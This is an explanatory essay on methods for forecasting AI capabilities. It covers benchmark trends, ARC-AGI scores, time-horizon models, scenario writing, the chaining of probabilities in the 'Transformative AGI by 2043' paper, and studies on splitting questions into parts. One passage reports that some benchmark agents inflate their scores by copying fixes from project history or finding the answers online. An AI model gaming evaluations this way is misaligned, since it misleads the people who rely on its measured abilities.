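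Workarounds may matter more than either date. For example, thousands of copies of an agent could practise a job and pool the results. Even if a system needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could together learn a new job faster than a person would. This works well for consulting or programming, but not for learning one client's tastes, which is what Patel wanted, because only that client can supply the feedback. The problem itself may also be easing. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, recent research suggests that methods for updating weights may be closer than most people assume. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that common techniques already reduce one classic difficulty, a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn.

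### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the broader claim that language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2026.

One of his arguments is that errors compound, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance $e$ of sending the answer permanently wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at one in 1,000, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. This is the product rule for steps applied to tokens, and it has the same weakness, since systems can recover from mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*,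 describe agents that work through thousands of actions and millions of tokens. To finish a million-token task half the time, an agent would need to average fewer than one fatal error per million tokens. That is possible if errors are extremely rare or, more plausibly, if few of them are fatal.

His other main argument is that text alone can't teach a system how the physical world behaves. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in around 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text in a large language model's training data. He would instead train systems on video to predict what happens next in abstract terms, so that they could plan by predicting the results of their actions.

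In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun argued that a language model of any size would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it, because he believed no text explains this. By the following year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations. He can still reply that describing a moving table is different from handling one, and robots do lag well behind chatbots. His argument is therefore much stronger for forecasts about physical work, such as plumbing, than for forecasts about desk work, such as bookkeeping.

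But suppose he is right that human-level AI needs a new kind of system. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the wait could still be short. The essay relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for processes that nobody understands, which expects them to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If the last advance of a given size came $a$ years ago, the chance that the next comes within $t$ years is

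$$P = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind language models, in 2017. Nine years later, the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

This is a good answer to anyone who moves from "a new paradigm is needed" to "not for a very long time", but it is less useful for setting a date. The same essay lists no advance between the multilayer neural networks of 1967 and the deep learning of 2010. Someone using the rule in 1976 would have given even odds on an advance by 1985, 25 years before the next one on the list. The rule also predicts an advance of a certain size, whereas LeCun's argument requires one that supplies a particular ability.

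### Tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt bases his own forecast on a narrower claim about what is missing. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he distinguishes between software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and that a computer can easily check, and work that depends on judgement.

AI benefits in both training and use when results are easy to check. During training, developers can reward correct results automatically. At work, an agent can write its own tests, see which ones fail, fix the program and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times as long. He expected the 50% horizon to reach years or decades by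 the end of 2026, although the 90% horizon would still be hours or days.

He also tried this himself by giving agents two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, along with an hour or two of written guidance. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard but checkable AI research task, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. Their main difficulty there was finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

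Greenblatt thinks such judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or from practice in the same field. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Even so, the results on checkable tasks raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He also forecasts a weaker milestone, when a leading AI company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median for that is early 2031. For the same milestone across industry and warfare, including physical work, his median is late 2034.

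A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post offers another explanation for the long horizons. A large crowd of people could also complete many of these projects, with each person spending only a few days fixing one failing test. By that measure, the agents' horizon might be a few days or a week. The strong results would then come from how easily the work divides, and wouldn't carry over to projects that someone has to understand as a whole. Greenblatt largely accepts this, but replies that a one-week horizon of this kind would be worth much more than an ordinary one, since companies can run many agents at once.

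The two explanations make different predictions about projects that have good automatic tests but tightly connected parts. AI should improve quickly on these projects if ease of checking matters more, but lag on them if ease of division does. In METR's results from November 2026, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This fits both explanations, because the design of an evaluation is hard to check and hard to divide.

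Neither explanation is a reason to treat judgement as fixed. Between 2021 and 2026, AI went from writing short pieces of code and doing unreliable arithmetic to writing whole programs and working on open problems in mathematics. This fits Erdil's warning against assuming that future AI will only get better at the tasks it does now. But past progress doesn't show which skills will come next, so a forecaster still needs evidence about judgement itself, such as how often experts accept an agent's choice of experiment.

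### ARC-AGI, a missing ability that arrived

One argument that AI systems lack a particular ability is old enough to check against later results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and made the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet held that language models mainly recombine patterns from their training data, so making them larger would not help much.

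For five years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in handling unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since released two harder versions. In ARC-AGI-3 an agent plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

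| Version | Early scores of AI systems | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (2020), about 5% (2024) | 75.7% (December 2024), 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Under 5% | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026), 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Chollet was right that larger models alone would make little progress on his puzzles. The missing ability came from training language models to reason at length, a method that built on the systems he doubted. Someone who accepted his diagnosis in early 2024 and concluded that success was many years away would have been wrong within months. AI has also progressed faster on each new version of the puzzles, taking five years to get from near zero to a majority of the points on the first, less than a year on the second and under six months on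 the third.

The scores are weaker evidence that AI now has the general ability Chollet described. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and developers can train models on similar ones, which is the problem he set out to avoid. A system that solved most of the first set could still fail nearly all of the second. Scores also depend on the software around a model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it used context-management features OpenAI had designed. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

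### Reading failed runs

Researchers can sometimes find out what an agent lacks by reading transcripts of its failed attempts. They label the cause of each failure, group the failures by cause, and ask whether a known improvement would remove each cause.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 of 100 bookkeeping tasks. It fails 20 because it can't open scanned documents, 12 because it stops early and 8 because it misunderstands the accounts. Adding an existing tool for reading scans could raise the success rate to 80% at most, but some of those 20 tasks would then fail for another reason. The agent completes 75% of the tasks whose documents it can open (60 of 80). At that rate, it would complete 15 of the 20, raising its overall success rate to 75%. A forecaster could expect that gain in the next software release, while fixing the 8 misunderstandings might require a better model.

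Kirgis and colleagues show that such causes can account for much of a score. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools contributed to at least half of the failures, and adding missing tools often improved results by over 10%. Some successes were also wrongly marked as failures. A scoring bug in one of METR's sets of tasks had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. Scores can also be too high, as when agents copy a fix from a project's history or find the answers online. Maintainers of software projects would reject about half the solutions that pass a well-known coding benchmark.

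Fixing one cause of failure often exposes another. When Greenblatt began automating small research projects, Claude Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the work. He mostly solved this with better instructions and software. Poor judgement then became the biggest obstacle. Counting failures in his early transcripts would have understated the problem of poor judgement, because many runs had failed before judgement mattered.

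*Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* proposes using the method to forecast. Researchers would measure how often successive models fail from each cause, such as losing track of a goal or misusing a tool, extrapolate those rates, and register predictions before new models come out. The plan has no results so far. Researchers may also struggle to label the causes consistently, and current agents fail so often from most of them that their failure rates may predict little about later agents.

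### Splitting progress into drivers

Another approach divides progress itself into causes and forecasts each one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did this with METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. They treated the horizon $h$ of a model released on date $d$ as the product of its base ability and the boost from training it to reason:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big]$$

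Here $b$ is base ability, $r$ is reasoning ability (zero for models without reasoning training), and the two $\gamma$ values set how much each contributes. Both $b$ and $r$ follow logistic curves, whose growth slows after the midpoint. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, reasoning kept the overall trend looking exponential after growth in base ability had begun to slow. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

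The flattening is built into the model, because each curve has a ceiling and growth must end unless someone adds a third driver. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove for a simplified version that at most a fourfold gain remains after the last curve passes its midpoint. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and don't claim a rigorous forecast. The data could hardly show which is right, because the model has more adjustable values than METR's line and they judged both on the same 15 systems used to fit them.

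Later measurements were well above the projection. If o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 doubled every 207 days, the figure would reach about eight hours by July 2026. After that, gains in reasoning could at most double it, not counting any remaining growth in base ability. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though Greenblatt calls that result unreliable, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. By November there were reports of tasks as long as a working week. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a plateau.

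The split does help locate the likely error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos describes a "striking leap in scores", and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Greenblatt's guess that larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause. If he is right, base ability had not levelled off. This is more informative than knowing only that a single curve was too low, because a forecaster can now ask how much further companies can expand pretraining.

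Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the paper as an example of people expecting a trend to bend just when they happen to be looking at it. The essay again recommends Lindy's law for someone with no model of the causes. The trend had run for seven years, counting from 2019, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within two more. Anyone who knows about chip supplies or training budgets should be able to improve on that estimate, but would need a model of what drives the trend.

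### Writing a scenario

A scenario combines several mechanisms in a month-by-month or year-by-year story, so its writer has to specify the order of events. In *AI 2027*, companies at first handle continual learning by retraining their models more and more often. Partway through 2027, after AI has sped up research, they find a more humanlike method. *AI 2027* therefore implies that AI can automate much of AI research before it learns as people do. Patel disputes this, and a forecast that gave only a date for AGI would not have shown the disagreement.

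Writing a scenario period by period also exposes missing causes. If agents run month-long projects in March, the writer has to explain how they were trained to do so, who checks their work and where the computing power comes from. This can show that a company would need the same chips for two purposes at once, or that a new method would have to go from discovery to wide use in a few weeks.

Each event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten events and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. But readers tend to find a more detailed scenario more likely, because the details supply reasons. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982, and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance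 that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

A forecaster can keep much of the benefit by writing the scenario in full and then crossing out every event that the target doesn't depend on. If the question is when AI will automate coding, the forecaster may need to keep the chip shortage but can cut the name of the company and the month of the product launch. Writing a second scenario, in which continual learning is necessary and takes until 2035, makes it harder to mistake the first for the only possible one.

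## Combining the parts into one probability

A forecaster who has judged every part still has to turn the judgements into one number. If the target happens exactly when all of the events $A_1$ to $A_n$ happen, its probability is

$$P = P(A_1)\times P(A_2\mid A_1)\times\cdots\times P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

Each term is the chance of an event given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probabilities of completing each step within a task multiply in the same way, but a tester can measure those by starting an AI agent at, say, the third step and counting how often it succeeds. The terms here are judgements, because nobody can make the earlier events happen repeatedly and count how often the next one follows.

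The formula is exact, but it magnifies small differences in those judgements. Ten steps at 70% each give a combined probability of 3%, ten at 80% give 11% and ten at 90% give 35%. Two forecasters who differ by 20 points on every step, perhaps because one is naturally more cautious, can differ by a factor of twelve in the combined probability.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the formula in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry for an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest question was how likely AGI was by 2043, with AGI defined as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

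Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set human cost at $25 an hour. An AI has to do the work for that amount or less, including computing, a robot body where the work needs one, and a share of the cost of training. They also took the contest to mean systems already in use on a large scale. They call this target "transformative AGI". An AI as clever as any person but far more expensive would not meet it.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
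|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies build enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause too long a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 0.67% |
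| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a calculation of its own. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. At 2023 prices, that much computing power would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expect chips to become 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, so the rest of the saving would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. They spread the amount it needs evenly over ten outcomes, from a 100,000th of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. Combining this with their forecast for chips gives 16%. (Combinations that cost exactly $25 an hour count as failures. Counting them as successes would give about 25%.)

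Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditional reasoning to combine their estimates for chips and power plants. They considered seven possible levels of demand and estimated an average chance of 51% that companies could make enough chips and 57% that they could generate enough power. Success with one makes success with the other more likely, because if AI needs few chips, it also needs little electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore worked out the joint chance at each level of demand and averaged the results, which gives 46%. Multiplying the two averages would have given 29%.

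No single step explains the low total. Even if running costs were certain to fall far enough, the product would be only 2.5%. The paper's ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. Reaching 10% would require raising several of them, or raising all of them to a mean of about 79%, and reaching the judges' upper estimate of 45% would require a mean of 92%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer, so a good sceptic should ask whether the method is fair.

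### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, argues that it usually isn't. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump had to pass six stages, and Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

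The low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely erred in the last two figures, which should have been Trump's chances given that he had already passed four stages. According to Arbital, such errors happen because forecasters don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, leave out other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities near one. Someone who wants a low answer can also get one by adding stages.

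The formula is correct and a forecaster can check for each of these habits, so Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use the method is too strong.

### Changing your mind after each success

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is slow, each has a 45% chance. All ten steps then succeed about 60% of the time if progress is fast and almost never if it is slow, so the overall probability is about 30%. Averaging the two cases first gives each step a 70% chance, and multiplying ten of those together gives 3%, which is far too low.

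Each success is evidence that progress is fast, which makes the next success more likely. The chance of success is 79% for the second step given the first, 90% for the fourth given the first three, and 95% for the tenth given the other nine. A forecaster who uses 70% for every step has estimated each one correctly on its own, but gets a combined probability that is a tenth of what it should be.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that its technical steps are related in this way, since better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and more capable robots could all result from one underlying trend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write in the paper that they did use conditional probabilities. For example, assuming that the world is on track for transformative AGI made them more optimistic about chip supply and efficiency, and more pessimistic about war and regulation.

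The first three steps also seem to overlap. When another commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, one of the paper's authors explained that it was the chance of having algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. The second step is about how long learning takes, and the third is about how much computing power AI needs. If the 60% already allows for part of those difficulties, multiplying the steps counts them twice. Removing the second step entirely would raise the total from 0.4% to 1%.

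### Routes the list leaves out

The formula gives the chance that every listed event happens. If the target could also happen without one of them, its probability is higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this problem by keeping the steps general. Their algorithm step doesn't specify a type of algorithm, and they invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set the robot step to 100%. But they assume that AI will run on ordinary transistors, and give a better technology about a 0.3% chance of arriving at scale in time.

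The commenter who saw one underlying trend also pointed out that the list has surprises that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. Nations might race to build it, an expensive early AGI might make the scientific breakthroughs needed for a cheap one, or rapid economic growth might pay for huge investments. If each has a 5% chance of putting a world that has fallen behind back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. One of the paper's authors replied that they hadn't assigned any probability to such scenarios, and including them was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

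The concession is important, but the 14% is no better supported than the 0.4%. The commenter chose the three 5% figures as round numbers for illustration, and at 1% each the total would be about 3%. The commenter also acknowledged that a world behind schedule may be decades behind, so a lucky surprise would need to have a larger effect than an unlucky one.

### Probabilities near one

By late March 2016, a good forecast of Trump's two remaining stages might have been 80% and 90%, which multiply to 72%. Arbital notes that such figures can sound overconfident, especially to people who have read that events judged 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time. But a forecaster who won't give any step more than 70% can't give ten required steps a combined chance of more than 3%.

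Only three of the ten probabilities in the paper are 90% or higher, and all three concern possible delays. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise against extreme confidence in technology forecasts unless a good argument, such as a law of physics, supports it. They follow this advice at most steps, but their estimates combine to give 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI will not arrive in time.

### When the delays would happen

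On the paper's figures, the first five steps have about a 1% chance of success by 2043, so if they do succeed, it will probably be shortly before then. The commenter argued that this leaves little time for a war or pandemic to interfere afterwards, and that the paper's combined 62% chance of derailment in the last five steps is therefore far too high.

The author who replied said that derailments come before transformative AGI. The first five probabilities assume that no disaster happens, and the last five give the chance that a disaster delays AGI in a world otherwise on track for it. On this reading, it makes sense to count the risks over the whole period, as the paper does for depressions, with a 10% chance of a depression within twenty years and a 50% chance that it causes too long a delay.

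The figure for war is harder to defend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would cause too long a delay, which multiply to 30%. They raised the 40% partly because rival countries might attack one that was close to AGI, but that danger exists only in the years when AGI is close. The author answered that expensive AGI would exist for quite some time before transformative AGI, so the danger could last many years. The author accepted that the estimated risk from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might be too high, because it assumed that chip production would stay as concentrated as it is now. The fifth step requires production to expand enormously, which could move much of it elsewhere.

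This objection can't change the total by much. Even without any of the last five steps, it would be only 1.1%.

### What has happened since 2023

The step for chips and power has the clearest new evidence. In early 2023, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $16 billion a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered it aggressive to assume continued growth of 50% a year, which would have brought revenue to roughly $65 billion a year by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports $89 billion of data-centre revenue in a single quarter, an annual rate of $356 billion. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices, so the number of chips has probably grown less. The growth is still a reason to raise the 46% estimate for this step, though even raising it to 100% would only about double the total probability.

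There is also some evidence about running costs. The Center for AI Safety limited Claude Fable 5 to $150 per freelance project, or about $13 per hour of human work, since the median project took people 11.5 hours. Running as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain for 11.5 hours would have cost at least $2.9 million at 2023 prices. Fable 5 failed most of the projects, and a system that could do them might need much more computation, but AI can clearly do some valuable work with far less computation than they attribute to a brain.

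Estimates of the brain's computation also differ. Erdil's figure is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, at least 100,000 times lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. Their figure is higher because they think a real neuron is about 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one, and that it computes whether to fire about 100 times a second, although it fires only about once a second. Dividing their whole range by 100,000 raises the chance of low enough running costs from 16% to 66%, and raises the combined probability only fourfold, from 0.4% to 1.6%.

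The evidence on learning is mixed. The paper argues that AI learns quickly when practice is easy and a computer can score the result, as in chess, and slowly when it has to practise in the real world, as in driving. Since then, AI has improved rapidly at programming tasks that a computer can check and more slowly at work that is hard to check, which fits that argument. The second step requires AI to learn quickly in nearly every job, so success in programming only partly supports it.

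The other steps are hard to judge so far. Researchers still disagree about whether present algorithms are enough, and may continue to until a system succeeds. The figures for disasters cover about twenty years, so three years without a disaster would change them only slightly. For example, the 40% risk of severe war would fall to about 35% if it were spread evenly over the period.

### Listing too many routes

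The opposite error makes an event look too likely. If any one of $n$ independent routes is enough, the chance that at least one works is

$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that route $i$ works. Ten routes at 5% each give 40%, and ten at 1% each give 10%. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance by intuition, so a forecaster who finds 5% a comfortably low number can make almost anything look likely by thinking of more routes.

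A long list of routes also adds little to the probability if they share a weakness. If ten ways for AI to learn to run a month-long project all require it to notice its own mistakes, and it can't, all ten fail.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten conditions that must all be met for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, so each condition is also a way it could fail to arrive. One way to check a forecast like theirs is to write the argument both as a list of required steps and as a list of possible failures, and see whether the probabilities still seem reasonable. Someone who gives a step a 70% chance should be able to describe what goes wrong the other 30% of the time, assuming every earlier step has succeeded.

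### Experiments on splitting questions

Few researchers have tested whether splitting a question into parts makes the answer more accurate. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate several parts that multiply to give it. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1.

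| Quantity (US unless stated) | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the country | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
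| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The last six quantities are in the millions or higher, and the participants were very unsure of them. Splitting the question helped with five of the six, though the improvement was statistically significant for only three. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about twentyfold, but their figure of 19.78 is the median difference between the two ratios. Splitting the question made the answers worse for three of the four smaller quantities.

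They found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed two earlier studies. On six problems with large, uncertain answers, splitting the question cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0, and on three others it cut the ratio from 18.0 to 5.7. On five problems with smaller, more familiar answers, splitting it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

The method works best when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and their errors were not independent. One part was the US population, which participants typically got wrong by a factor of about two.

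Splitting the question also did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. Those who estimated the parts expected 33% to, but only 9% did.

These experiments tested estimates of quantities, not probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong note that a very small probability, such as the risk of dying from botulism next year, could also count as an extreme number. Splitting the question might therefore help with very rare events, but they didn't test this. Their results are even weaker evidence that splitting helps with forecasts between 10% and 90%, where a direct guess can't be wrong by a factor of 50.

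*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared forecasts built from parts with direct forecasts. Splitting helped in some of the studies they describe. For example, people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. But splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if forecasters tire of making so many judgements.

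The post concludes that such studies offer little support for multiplying the probabilities of events, because they differ too much from that method. A commenter thinks the evidence against the method is equally weak, but the post's author counts conceptual objections like Yudkowsky's as decent evidence against it. The post suggests a quick test in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, either splitting it into parts or answering it directly, at random. They could produce 70 forecasts in under six hours.

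### The total first, then the parts

Since the evidence doesn't clearly favour either method, a forecaster can use both and try to explain any difference between the results. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, companies will sell an AI system that can close a small firm's monthly accounts. The forecaster should write down a probability for the whole event before listing any parts, so that the parts can't influence it. Say this first estimate is 40%.

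The forecaster then estimates the probability of each part, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. There might be an 80% chance that AI can handle the firm's documents, a 60% chance that it can reconcile the books accurately, an 80% chance that it costs less than a bookkeeper and a 70% chance that a company sells it. Multiplying these gives a 27% chance that all four happen.

MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people with two different estimates usually settled on a figure in between. Averaging leaves any mistake in place. Here the 70% looks too low. If a system works and costs less than a bookkeeper, some company will almost certainly sell it. The forecaster may have been thinking of today's accounting software instead of a world in which the first three steps have succeeded. Raising the figure to 95% brings the combined probability to 36%. The rest of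 the difference between the two estimates might come from a route the forecaster left out, such as connecting the software to the firm's bank.

If the forecaster can defend all four parts and can't think of another route, they should lower the 40% instead. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this when their product was much lower than their intuitive estimate. Their critics' objections suggest they should first have looked harder for mistakes in the parts.

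A group of forecasters can also compare how much they disagree under each method. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend keeping the direct estimates if they vary less than the totals built from parts. A wide spread in those totals suggests that the parts are no easier to judge than the original question.

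## Checking the forecast against past forecasts and against the trend

Before relying on a probability built from parts, a forecaster can check how accurate similar forecasts have been and what the trend implies for the same question. Few past forecasts are precise enough to grade, and the grader is often the person who made the forecast.

In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and Levermore (2023) graded their answers. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a collaboration with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares the median predictions with the results. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers the group's own scenario.

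Two more forecasts still lack a result. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports the scores that computer scientists expected AI to get in 2026 on tests for adults. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the dates that entrants in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament predicted for advanced AI. The entrants included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

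| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: tasks feasible by early 2022 | About 9 of 32 | 10 | 1 too few | Levermore |
| 2016 survey: write good Python code | 2026 | By early 2022 | At least 4 years too late | Levermore |
| 2016 survey: win at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by early 2022 | At least 18 months too early | Levermore |
| 2025 survey: RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | Epoch AI |
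| 2025 survey: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey: OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey: Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Epoch AI |
| 2025 survey: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low | Epoch AI |
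| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | $2 billion too low | AI Futures Project |
| *AI 2027*: an AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early | AI Futures Project |
| OECD experts: AI answers every adult literacy and numeracy question | 2026 | Ungraded | Unknown | None yet |
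| Tournament: advanced AI | 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters) | Pending | Unknown | None yet |

### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

The researchers in the 2016 survey estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore allowed for that year by counting a task as feasible by early 2022 if someone had publicly achieved it by February 2023.

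Four tasks arrived roughly on time, meaning the researchers had given them at least even odds of being achieved by then. These were winning at poker, sorting very long lists, answering simple factual questions and grouping unfamiliar objects. Six arrived early, including writing Python code, transcribing speech and turning a photograph into a video. Four others with at least even odds were late: winning at Angry Birds, winning at StarCraft, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

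He measured their accuracy with the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $p_i$ is the probability given to task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They judged the overall pace well, since their score would have been 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away and 0.29 if the dates had been 1.5 times closer.

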